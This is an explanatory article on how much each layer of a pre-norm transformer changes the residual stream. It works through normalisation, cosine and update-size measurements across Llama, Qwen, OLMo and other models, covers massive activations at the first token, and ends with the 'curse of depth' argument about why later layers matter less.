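# How much each layer of a pre-norm transformer changes the residual stream, and what that says about depth

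## What is the residual stream of a pre-norm transformer?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Such a model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each token, which token is likely to come next. It does this with a stack of layers that have the same structure but different weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's LLaMA-2 7B has 32 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. For each token, the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer computes another vector of the same length and adds it to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream.

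In most trained models, the vector a layer adds is small compared with the residual stream it is added to. The stream is therefore nearly the same from one layer to the next, and it is not obvious what a model gains from having dozens of layers.

"Residual stream" is a term from interpretability research, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that layers use to pass their results to one another and that does no processing of its own.

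### One token from start to end

Take the text "The capital of France is", suppose that each word is one token, and follow the last one. The model first looks up "is" in a table, the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each entry in the vocabulary. In LLaMA-2 7B the vocabulary has about 32,000 entries and each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vector for "is" at this stage is the same as in any other sentence. (Some models also add a vector that depends on the token's position.)

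The vector then passes through the layers, each of which has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines attention as computing a "query" from the current token and a "key" and a "value" from each token that the current token can attend to. It compares the query with every key, turns the results into weights, and returns the weighted sum of the values. In a language model of this kind, a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. At "is", attention might put a large weight on "France" and so bring information about France into the stream of "is".

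The second sublayer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), works on each token separately, so anything it does with the information about France, it does without using the other tokens again. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers (for instance, replacing every negative number with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

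After the last layer, the model rescales the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This produces one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and in a good model "Paris" should have a high probability.

Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers. The embedding would go straight to the unembedding, so the model could predict the next token only from the current one. At best, it could learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Any use a real model makes of earlier tokens must therefore come from what the layers add to the residual stream.

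### The pre-norm equations

Write $h_l$ for the stream of one token as it enters layer $l$, so that $h_0$ is the embedding. A pre-norm layer performs two additions:

$$\hat h_l = h_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l))$$

Norm stands for normalisation, which scales a vector to a standard size (formula below). The notation doesn't show that attention also takes in the normalised streams of earlier tokens, although it returns a vector for this token alone.

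In both lines, the first term on the right is the old stream, unchanged. The path that carries it forward is called the skip connection. "Pre-norm" means that the normalisation comes before the sublayer. It acts on a copy of the stream, so neither line rescales the stream itself.

The update of layer $l$ is the difference between the stream after the layer and the stream before it:

$$f_l = h_{l+1} - h_l = \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)) + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l))$$

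Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, call this quantity the layer's contribution. With it one can unroll the whole model. The first layer gives $h_1 = h_0 + f_0$, the second gives $h_2 = h_1 + f_1 = h_0 + f_0 + f_1$, and after all $L$ layers

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} f_l$$

The final stream is the embedding plus all updates. Every term has a coefficient of one, which *Loopback Transformer* (2026) makes explicit in its version of the formula. An update from the first layer therefore reaches the end at full strength, just like an update from the last. A later layer can remove it only by adding its opposite. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads do this.

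Each $f_l$ depends on the stream that the earlier layers produced, so although the final stream is a sum of updates, it is not a linear function of the embedding. John Hewitt stresses this point in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*.

### The older design: post-norm

The original transformer of 2017 put the normalisation after each addition:

$$\hat h_l = \mathrm{Norm}(h_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(h_l))$$

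$$h_{l+1} = \mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\hat h_l))$$

In a post-norm transformer, the sublayers work on the stream directly, and normalisation then rescales the total, including everything that earlier layers added. The stream is therefore no longer a plain sum. *Transformers without Tears* (Nguyen and Salazar, 2019) explains why this matters in a deep network. If each step multiplies the old stream by 0.9 before adding to it, the original vector shrinks to about 3 percent of its size after 32 steps. If the factor is 1.1, the vector grows to about 21 times its size. The same products appear in the gradients, which are used to adjust each weight during training, and can make them vanish or explode. A factor of exactly one prevents both along the skip path. Nguyen and Salazar conjecture that normalisation in the path acts much like a factor other than one.

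Experiments confirm that post-norm models are harder to train. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, trained a post-norm model to translate German into English. It scored about 34 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, with a warm-up phase, in which the training steps start very small and grow gradually, but at most 8.45 without one. Pre-norm models reached comparable quality without warm-up. The paper's theoretical explanation for the difference is that the gradients near the output of a post-norm model are large at the start of training.

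A pre-norm model is not necessarily better when both designs train well. On a large English–German data set, Nguyen and Salazar got 27.58 BLEU with post-norm and 26.83 with pre-norm. In *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two nine-layer models, one pre-norm and one post-norm, that were otherwise the same and had all layers active from the start. Their losses were nearly identical, at 2.7603 and 2.7607. Post-norm does worse at larger scale. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each design, and their post-norm model with 1.3 billion weights still failed to converge properly.

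Pre-norm is therefore the usual choice today. Srivastava and Kanan examined 16 open models and class the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models as pre-norm, along with OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Their pre-norm group also includes Pythia and Phi-2, which run attention and MLP in parallel rather than in sequence, but the update is still whatever the layer adds. The exceptions to pre-norm often keep the unrolled sum too, because they don't normalise the running total. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, counts as post-norm, but it normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. Google's Gemma 3 normalises both before and after each sublayer, according to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*. A few newer models abandon the plain sum. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one that uses a weighted sum of earlier outputs instead, with weights that the model computes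 for each token.

### Length and direction

Measuring how much a layer changes the stream requires a few ideas from geometry, which we can illustrate with a three-dimensional stream. Suppose the stream is $h = (1, 5, 7)$ and a layer adds the update $f = (2, 1, -1)$, giving $(3, 6, 6)$.

The length of a vector, written $\lVert h \rVert$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For $h$ that is $\sqrt{1 + 25 + 49} = \sqrt{75}$, or about 8.66. The update has length $\sqrt{6}$, about 2.45, which is 28 percent of the stream's length.

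Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores lengths. To compute it, multiply two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by both lengths:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, −1 for opposite ones and 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal). The stream and the update in the example are orthogonal, since $1 \cdot 2 + 5 \cdot 1 - 7 \cdot 1 = 0$. Csordás and colleagues interpret an update with positive cosine similarity to the stream as strengthening something already there, one with negative similarity as erasing something, and an orthogonal one as writing something new. They caution that an update may do several of these at once, in which case the cosine similarity does not show the new part.

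The new stream $(3, 6, 6)$ has length 9, only slightly longer than the old one, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.96. The update was more than a quarter as long as the old stream and at right angles to it, but it turned the stream by only about 16 degrees. Cosine similarity therefore stays close to 1 even when updates are not tiny.

### What normalisation removes

Most current models use RMS normalisation, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as a cheaper form of the earlier layer normalisation. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries:

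$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} \, g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries, and each $g_i$ is a gain, a learned weight for entry $i$ that is the same for every input. We set the gains to 1 for now. The squares of the entries in $(1, 5, 7)$ add up to 75, so their mean is 25 and the root mean square is 5. Dividing each entry by 5 gives the normalised vector $(0.2, 1, 1.4)$.

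If the stream doubles to $(2, 10, 14)$, its root mean square doubles to 10, and the division again gives $(0.2, 1, 1.4)$. Any other positive factor cancels in the same way, and the gains do not change this because they are applied after the division. Multiplying the whole stream by a positive constant therefore leaves the next sublayer's input and output the same. (Implementations add a tiny number under the root to avoid dividing by zero, so the equality is very slightly inexact.) Because of the final normalisation, the logits do not depend on the stream's length either. The length does, however, determine how much an update of a given size changes the stream's direction.

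Layer normalisation, which GPT-2 and many other older models use, first subtracts the mean of the entries. Every sublayer of a pre-norm model therefore removes the mean before using the stream, so the mean carries no usable information. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a model can be converted into an equivalent one with RMS normalisation. The mean can still distort measurements of the stream. Layer normalisation gives the same output for $(101, 105, 107)$ and $(1, 5, 7)$, but the first vector is about 21 times as long.

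### Linear maps and R²

Several experiments on depth test whether a simpler function, usually a linear map, could replace a layer. A linear map multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, so each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, with the same weights for every input. Doubling the input therefore doubles the output. RMS normalisation is not linear, because doubling its input leaves its output unchanged. The MLP also applies a non-linear function, and attention computes its weights non-linearly.

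To find the best linear map for a layer, researchers collect many pairs of inputs and outputs and choose the matrix with the smallest squared error. The usual measure of success is R², the share of the variance that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert y - \hat y \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert y - \bar y \rVert^2}$$

where $y$ is a true output, $\hat y$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average of the true outputs. Suppose the true values are 2, 4 and 6 and the predictions 3, 4 and 5. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average to 8, so R² is 0.75. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. On data that played no part in the fitting, a bad map can score below 0. The result also depends on what one asks the map to predict. The stream after a layer contains the stream before it, which a linear map can copy for free, and the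 update does not offer that advantage.

### The question about depth

Without layers, a model could predict the next token only from the current one, so everything else it computes comes from the layer updates in the unrolled sum. Csordás and colleagues describe two ways a model might use dozens of layers if each changes the vector only slightly. Later layers may build on the results of earlier ones and so compute things that a shallow model could not. Or a deep model may do the same kinds of computation as a shallow one, spread over more and smaller steps. The sum is compatible with both, because it shows what each layer added but not how much that addition depended on earlier layers.

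## How much does each layer change the residual stream?

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports how long the update is relative to the residual stream, averaged over all layers, for six models. The averages range from 18 to 54 percent, with the smallest in the deepest model. Individual updates vary widely. Most updates in the middle of a deep model are small, while the first layers can add vectors many times longer than the stream they start from. At the first token of a text, a single layer can make the stream hundreds of times longer than at other tokens.

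### Two measurements

The relative update size of a layer is the length of its update divided by the length of the stream that enters the layer. Researchers usually report it together with the cosine similarity between the update and that stream:

$$r_l = \frac{\lVert f_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}, \qquad c_l = \cos(f_l, h_l)$$

Both definitions also work for a single sublayer. For the MLP, $\hat h_l$, the stream after attention has added its output, replaces $h_l$.

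These two numbers determine how the length of the stream changes and by what angle $\theta$ the stream turns:

$$\frac{\lVert h_{l+1} \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert} = \sqrt{1 + 2 r_l c_l + r_l^2}, \qquad \tan\theta = \frac{r_l\sqrt{1 - c_l^2}}{1 + r_l c_l}$$

An update of relative size 0.2 at right angles to the stream makes the stream 2 percent longer and turns it by 11.3 degrees. If the cosine between the update and the stream is 0.3 instead of zero, the stream grows by 8 percent and turns by 10.2 degrees. If the cosine is −0.3, the stream shrinks by 4 percent and turns by 11.5 degrees. For small updates, the sign of the cosine therefore affects the stream's length but hardly changes how far it turns.

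Csordás and colleagues read a positive cosine as strengthening, a negative one as erasing, and a cosine of zero as writing something new. This reading assumes that different features have orthogonal directions. Many researchers think that models store more features than the stream has dimensions, which forces the directions to overlap (superposition), and Csordás and colleagues warn that their reading may then not fully hold. Even without overlap, the cosine can mislead when an update does more than one of these things. Suppose the stream contains two orthogonal features $A$ and $B$ in equal amounts, and a layer adds some $A$ and removes the same amount of $B$. The cosine is zero, although the layer has written nothing new.

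When an update has a cosine of −0.2 with the stream, the part that points against the stream is a fifth as long as the whole update, and the part at right angles to the stream is 98 percent as long. So a layer that "erases" in this sense still puts most of its update into other directions. But a cosine of −0.2 is far from chance, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016.

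### Measurements on Llama and Qwen

Csordás and colleagues measured both quantities in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten random grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The relative update size stays fairly steady through the first half of the model, then drops sharply near the middle, most of all in the attention sublayers. It stays low until the last few layers, where it rises again.

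The cosine changes at about the same depth. It is close to zero in the first layer, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as the layer mainly bringing in information from neighbouring tokens. It is then mostly positive for a stretch, and tends to be negative in the rest of the first half. Around the middle it abruptly becomes positive, and later layers mostly add to what the stream already contains.

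Ten problems is a small sample, but the same pattern appears in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. It is weaker in the Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 8B and 14B, the relative size of the later layers' contributions falls less than in Llama, especially in the 14B model. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers contribute less than the late ones. A drop in the middle is therefore common in pre-norm models but not necessary.

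The depth of the sign change varies too. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) located it in twelve models from the Qwen2.5 family, including versions trained to write long chains of reasoning. They used three test sets, from everyday sentence completion to competition mathematics. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model and test set, the average cosine turned from negative to positive between 56 and 75 percent of the way through the model, usually closer to two thirds than to the middle. The exception was a 7B maths model on GSM8K, where the change came at 43 percent.

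Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, repeated the measurements on GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Llama models of up to 14 billion weights. Their texts were short stories that give several family relations, and the model has to combine these relations to work out how two people are related. In most of the models, updates were nearly orthogonal to the stream in the middle layers, then became smaller and more aligned with it in later layers. The main exception was Phi-1, where the trend in the cosine appeared to be reversed. The values also depend on the text. In models that the researchers had trained further on this task, the cosine was markedly lower for stories with longer chains of relations.

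### From "Deja Vu" to the models of 2026

Earlier measurements came from work on making models faster. In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) wanted to predict which attention heads and MLP neurons were needed in each layer for a given token, so that the computer could skip the rest. Predicting this just before each layer would have taken too much time, so they asked whether they could use one layer's input to predict which heads and neurons would be needed in the next. This works only if the stream changes slowly.

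Liu and colleagues ran seven sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, on web text and computed the cosine similarity between the residual streams at neighbouring layers. The median was above 0.95 in all seven. In OPT-175B it was about 0.99 from the second layer on, and the biggest change came in the first layer. Similarity stayed high even between layers a few steps apart. They also measured the lengths and found that the stream was much longer than the output of either sublayer. If the update is orthogonal to the stream, a cosine of 0.99 means that the update is 0.14 times as long as the stream and turns it by 8 degrees.

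Gahtan and colleagues report figures for more recent models. They divide the update by the stream after the layer, which gives a slightly smaller number than using the stream before it. The last column converts their means, assuming that updates are orthogonal to the stream.

| Model | Layers | Update / stream after layer | Update / stream before layer (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
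| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The models differ in many ways besides depth, so the table alone cannot show that adding layers makes updates smaller. Gahtan and colleagues average the stream over all tokens of a passage, and measuring each token separately could give somewhat different values.

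Two papers seem to disagree about the direction of the updates. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models on 16 million tokens and described the updates as nearly orthogonal to the stream at every depth. *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (2026) splits each update into parts parallel and perpendicular to the stream, and reports that substantial parallel parts persist across depth in two Qwen3 models.

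Part of the disagreement may be a matter of wording. If $c$ is the cosine between the update and the stream, the part of the update parallel to the stream is $|c|/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as long as the perpendicular part. At a cosine of 0.3, that is 31 percent, which one could fairly call substantial, but the angle between the update and the stream is still 73 degrees. The papers also average the cosine differently. Lombardo and colleagues average its absolute value, so they cannot distinguish erasing from strengthening. Csordás and colleagues keep the sign, so an average near zero in their plots could come from updates that are all orthogonal to the stream or from positive and negative values that cancel across tokens.

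### What a high cosine between neighbouring layers can hide

Csordás and colleagues also computed the cosine between the streams of neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 70B and found it very high, often close to 1. They do not consider this very informative. The streams of different tokens in a transformer tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy, and the component they share raises every cosine.

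For example, suppose the stream consists of a part of length 10 that is the same for every token and layer, and a part of length 1 that depends on the token. A layer then replaces the token's part with an orthogonal one of the same length. Everything specific to the token has changed, but the cosine between the old and new streams is 100/101, or about 0.99, the value Liu and colleagues found in OPT-175B. The relative update size is only 0.14, so neither measurement reveals the replacement.

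Real layers don't necessarily behave like this. The example only shows that two vectors can be nearly the same and still carry substantially different information about the token. Subtracting the average stream over many tokens before comparing layers removes the part that tokens share.

### How far small steps can go

Even without a common part, similarity between neighbours says little about the distance from start to end. Suppose every layer adds an update of relative size 0.2, orthogonal to the original stream and to all the other updates. By Pythagoras, each layer multiplies the squared length of the stream by $1 + 0.2^2 = 1.04$. After 80 layers, the length has grown by a factor of

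$$1.04^{80/2} \approx 4.8$$

Every update is orthogonal to the original stream, so the final stream still contains the original vector unchanged but is 4.8 times as long. The cosine between the original and final streams is therefore 1/4.8, or 0.21, and the angle is 78 degrees, even though each layer turned the stream by only 11 degrees.

Eighty turns of 11 degrees add up to about 900 degrees, which would be two and a half circles if they all lay in one plane. In the example, each turn is into a new dimension, so the angle to the starting vector approaches 90 degrees but never exceeds it. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes.

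| Relative update size | Cosine of neighbouring streams | Turn per layer | Growth in length after 80 layers | Angle to the start after 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 2.9° | 1.1 times | 25° |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 5.7° | 1.5 times | 48° |
| 0.2 | 0.981 | 11.3° | 4.8 times | 78° |
| 0.3 | 0.958 | 16.7° | 31 times | 88° |

Neighbour cosines of 0.995 and 0.958 are both close to 1, but over 80 layers they lead to very different total changes in the residual stream. The total also depends on how the updates relate to one another. If every second layer exactly undid the previous layer's update, the stream would end where it began, however large the updates were. Real updates are neither mutually orthogonal nor exact opposites, so one has to measure how far the stream ends up from its starting point.

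*Write Back the Δ* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the residual stream between layers of Gemma 3 1B, using a thousand passages of web text. The streams at adjacent layers were very similar, and the difference grew steadily with the number of layers between them.

Ye and colleagues then tested whether the accumulated difference is useful to the model. They took the stream at a deep layer, fed it back into an earlier layer of the same model without retraining, and measured perplexity, a measure of next-token prediction error (lower is better). In Gemma 3 4B, feeding the stream of layer 18 back into layer 9 lowered perplexity from 23.7 to 22.8. Feeding back only the difference between the two streams, scaled in the same way, lowered it further, to 21.9. Feeding back the stream of layer 9 itself raised perplexity slightly, to 23.9. The ranking was the same in three other models. The useful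 part of the deep stream was thus what the intermediate layers had added, and the part shared with the earlier layer diluted it.

### Large updates in the first and last layers

At the token that opens every text, the first layer starts from a very short vector. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that this token's embedding has a length of 1.13 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.14 in Mistral-7B. In the Llama model, the stream at this token has a length of 19.9 after the first layer, so the layer must have added a vector more than 16 times as long as the embedding. The embedding is still present in the sum, but only as a small part of it.

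This helps explain why relative update size is hard to plot. Csordás and colleagues cut off the vertical axis at 1.5 for several models. Curth and colleagues left out the first quarter of the layers and the final layer because the contributions there were so much larger that they would have hidden the differences elsewhere.

Lombardo and colleagues found that the absolute length of the update grows throughout the model, and that this growth accelerates in roughly the last fifth of the layers, by up to a factor of ten. Csordás and colleagues saw the update shrink relative to the stream in the second half of Llama, which is compatible with this finding because the stream also grows with depth. The late updates are more closely aligned with the stream than earlier ones in all eight models, and they concentrate on fewer directions in seven of the eight. The MLP contributes most of their length.

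Lombardo and colleagues interpret this last phase as the model encoding its predicted token in a form that the unembedding matrix can decode. Their evidence is correlational, since they did not intervene on the updates. But the interpretation fits the architecture, because the logits depend only on the direction of the final stream, and a late layer needs a long update to change the direction of a long vector.

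### Massive activations at the first token

The largest updates occur at very few tokens, usually including the first. At these tokens, a few entries of the stream reach values far above anything at other tokens, called massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through several Llama and Qwen models. The values are ordinary until one or two early sublayers add enormous numbers to the same few entries. This happens in the MLP of layer 2 in Llama 2 7B and in the MLP of layer 7 in Qwen3 8B.

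After that, the skip connections carry the values forward. The middle layers typically add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the values already in these entries. Near the end of the model, one or a few sublayers add numbers of about the same size as those values but with the opposite sign, which returns the entries to normal. The length of the residual stream at the first token follows the same pattern in Llama-3.2-3B. It is about 594 at layer 5, still 594 at layer 20, and 248 at layer 27, the last layer.

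Sun and colleagues trace the jump to the form of the MLP in these models. It computes two linear projections of its input, passes one of them through a smooth function, multiplies the two entry by entry, and applies a final matrix. For the tokens in question, the smooth function leaves its input almost unchanged. The MLP then essentially multiplies two linear functions of the same vector, which makes the output quadratic. For each of the few affected entries $k$, it is approximately

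$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)_k \approx \lambda_k \, (s \cdot x)^2$$

where $x$ is the normalised stream, $s$ a particular direction of length 1, and $\lambda_k$ a very large number. Normalisation fixes the length of $x$, so the result depends on how well its direction matches $s$. A token that matches twice as well receives four times the output. The affected entries share nearly the same $s$, which is why they all become large together and in almost fixed proportions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise identifies the MLP of one layer as the main source, with the normalisation before it regulating the scale.

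Models differ greatly in how extreme the first token becomes. Gahtan and colleagues compared the length of its stream with that of other tokens at each layer. The highest ratio was 310 in Llama-3.1-8B and 203 in Mistral-7B, both at layer 2. It was 11 in Gemma-3-12B, at layer 7, and between 3 and 6 in five Qwen3.5 models. The ratio never exceeded 1.5 in OLMo 2 7B and 13B, which normalise each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream.

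*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* gives a ratio of only about 14 for Mistral-7B. The choice of layer probably explains the difference. The first token's stream stays the same length through the middle of the model while other tokens' streams grow, so the ratio is highest right after the jump and then falls.

These giant updates carry no information about the text. Llama and Mistral put the same special token at the start of every input, and the first token can attend only to itself, so its stream is identical for every prompt. Across eight measured prompts, the variation was exactly zero at every layer. The first token can still influence later tokens, because they attend to it. Sun and colleagues argue that normalisation turns the massive activations into a nearly constant input, which the model can use like extra weights. They also suppressed the massive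 activations by changing the normalisation, without making the model worse at predicting text.

### Keeping the first token out of the averages

This one exceptional vector can distort an average over tokens. If a layer's relative update size is 100 at the first token of a 500-token text and 0.2 at every other token, the mean is about 0.4, twice the value at nearly all tokens. In the layers after the jump, the first token's ratio is close to zero, which lowers the mean only slightly. Averages of cosines are less sensitive to a single token, because every cosine lies between −1 and 1.

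Averaging the vectors themselves before measuring anything is riskier. At layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's stream is 310 times as long as the others, so in an average over 512 tokens it contributes a vector about 0.6 times as long as a typical stream. The other 511 streams point in various directions and partly cancel, so their combined contribution may well be shorter. The average could then mostly reflect the first token, which is the same in every passage.

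Gahtan and colleagues tested how much this affects an index they compute from such averages. The index is lower when the streams of different layers are more alike. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 24 percent below a theoretical reference value, and 41 percent below when they scaled every token's stream to length 1 before averaging. The same scaling moved Gemma-3-12B from 17 percent above the reference to 34 percent below it, so it no longer looked like an exception among the sixteen models. Scaling barely changed the index for OLMo 2, which has no such extreme tokens.

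Scaling every token's vector to the same length is one safeguard, and it also handles massive activations at tokens other than the first. Leaving out the first token is easier but misses those. Gahtan and colleagues also tried using only the second token of each passage, which avoids the first token but ignores nearly all the text. In Qwen3.5-9B, this moved the index from 41 percent below the reference to 16 percent below, although the first token's vector is not very long in that model. As another control, they removed the direction along which the averaged streams vary most. For relative update sizes, taking the median over tokens is enough to keep one extreme ratio from dominating, and plotting the first token separately shows what the median leaves out.

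## Why are the updates of later layers relatively small, and do other designs enlarge them?

In a pre-norm transformer with random weights, the relative update size falls as one over the square root of the layer number. This happens because each layer's input is normalized, so its output stays roughly the same size while the residual stream grows. Training changes this pattern because later layers can learn to produce larger outputs. Researchers have also tried to give later layers more influence by changing the architecture or the training method. Some of these changes lower the loss and some make later layers matter more, but a change that does one does not always do the other.

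### Updates before training

Normalisation gives every layer an input of the same size. Before training, when all weights are random, the layers therefore return outputs of about the same length, however long the stream has become. Take this length as 1, and suppose that the embedding has length 1 as well. The outputs of layers with independent random weights are almost orthogonal to one another, so their squared lengths add up. If we number the layers from 1, the stream that enters layer $l$ is the sum of the embedding and $l-1$ updates, which gives

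$$\lVert h_l \rVert \approx \sqrt{l}, \qquad r_l = \frac{\lVert f_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}$$

The relative update size is 0.5 at layer 4, 0.2 at layer 25 and 0.11 at layer 81, where an update turns the stream by about 6 degrees. The sum of the turns across all layers grows only with the square root of the depth, so doubling the number of layers increases it by roughly 40 percent.

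This simple rule is fairly close for trained models, on average. For models with 12 and 64 layers, it predicts average updates of 41 and 21 percent of the stream after the layer, and Gahtan and colleagues measured 54 and 18 percent. The rule does not predict the sudden drop in the middle of the Llama models.

De and Smith (2020) made the same argument for image networks in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*. These networks use batch normalisation, which standardises each feature across a batch of examples. They use the variance of the stream's entries, which is proportional to the squared length when the mean is zero. At initialisation, the stream entering layer $l$ has a variance of about $l$, and the layer's output contributes $1/(l+1)$ of the variance of the stream leaving it. Without normalisation, a layer's output would grow with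 its input, so each layer would double the variance and every update would be as long as the stream it is added to.

De and Smith consider small updates an advantage, because signals and gradients pass through such layers almost unchanged. To test this, they removed normalisation and multiplied each layer's output by a single learned number. When this number started at one over the square root of the depth, a 1,000-layer network reached 94.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification test, against 94.6 percent with batch normalisation. Even 100-layer networks failed to train when it started at 1. Another variant divided the stream by $\sqrt{2}$ after every layer. This kept the stream's variance constant, so the signal did not explode, but each update was still as large as the stream, and training failed at 1,000 layers. Small updates therefore help make very deep networks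 trainable, and a design that enlarges them has to keep training stable in some other way.

### What training changes

A later layer can make up for the longer stream by producing a longer output. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) estimates that if $L$ layers have each added an independent vector of length 1, the next layer needs an output of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to overwrite their sum.

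*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) gives two reasons why it is difficult for a layer to produce a longer output. The layer's input has a fixed size, so a longer output requires larger weights, and most language models are trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. The normalisation gains are often exempt from weight decay, however, and *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* identifies them as the likely source of the growing outputs.

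The other difficulty is that the normalised input does not include the stream's length, so a layer can scale its update to the typical length across tokens but not to the length at each token. Figliolia and Millidge grouped streams that point in similar directions and compared their lengths. Within a group, the 10th percentile was 0.72 to 0.81 times the group's mean, depending on the model, and the 90th percentile was 1.21 to 1.30 times the mean. Streams that give a layer almost the same input can therefore differ considerably in length, and the same update changes the direction of the shorter ones more.

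Outputs grow despite weight decay. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the variance of the residual stream in a pre-norm model with 1.5 billion parameters. At initialisation, the variance grew roughly linearly with depth, as the rule predicts. After training on 6.3 billion tokens, it grew exponentially with depth.

In the 48-layer GPT2-XL, the length of the residual stream grows steadily by about 4.5 percent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, which makes it nearly five times as long. These figures exclude the first token. Most other open models also have long stretches of exponential growth, although the stream gets shorter in parts of some models.

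The growth in GPT2-XL seems to come from the weights. The matrices through which attention heads write to the stream get larger with depth, at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When the MLPs receive random vectors of standard size instead of real streams, their outputs grow from layer 30 to layer 43 at the same exponential rate as in normal use, even though the random inputs are the same kind of vector at every depth. The comparison is imperfect because random vectors activate about four times as many neurons as real streams do and produce much longer outputs.

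A likely reason for the growth is that normalisation makes old information hard to erase. A layer would need an old vector's length to cancel it exactly, but normalisation removes that length from the layer's input. Writing new information at a slightly greater length is easier, and it shrinks the old information's share of the total. The first token is an exception that fits this explanation. Its stream is the same for every text, so a late layer can learn to write the exact opposite of the massive activations there.

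A growth rate of 4.5 percent does not reveal how large the updates are. Setting the formula for the growth of the stream equal to 1.045 gives a different update size for each cosine:

| Cosine between update and stream | Relative update size | Turn per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0° |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 7° |
| 0 | 0.30 | 17° |
| −0.2 | 0.56 | 32° |

An update of 4.5 percent along the stream lengthens it as much as an orthogonal update of 30 percent, but only the orthogonal one changes its direction. If the growth rate and the cosine between update and stream stay constant, the relative update size does too, so late updates can be as large relative to the stream as early ones, even though the stream grows exponentially. At layer 41, an orthogonal update of 30 percent would be about twice the 16 percent that the rule for random weights gives.

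### The "Curse of Depth"

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that the growing variance makes nearly half the layers of modern language models less effective than they should be. Their argument is about the Jacobian, the matrix that says how a small change in a layer's input changes its output. For a pre-norm sublayer with function $f$, it is

$$J = I + J_f \, J_{\mathrm{Norm}}$$

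The identity matrix $I$ comes from the skip connection, which passes every change on unaltered. The second term describes what the sublayer adds. When the entries of the stream have standard deviation $\sigma$, normalisation divides any small change by about $\sigma$. If $J_f$ stays the same while $\sigma$ grows, the second term shrinks and the Jacobian approaches the identity. The sublayer then responds only weakly to what earlier layers wrote.

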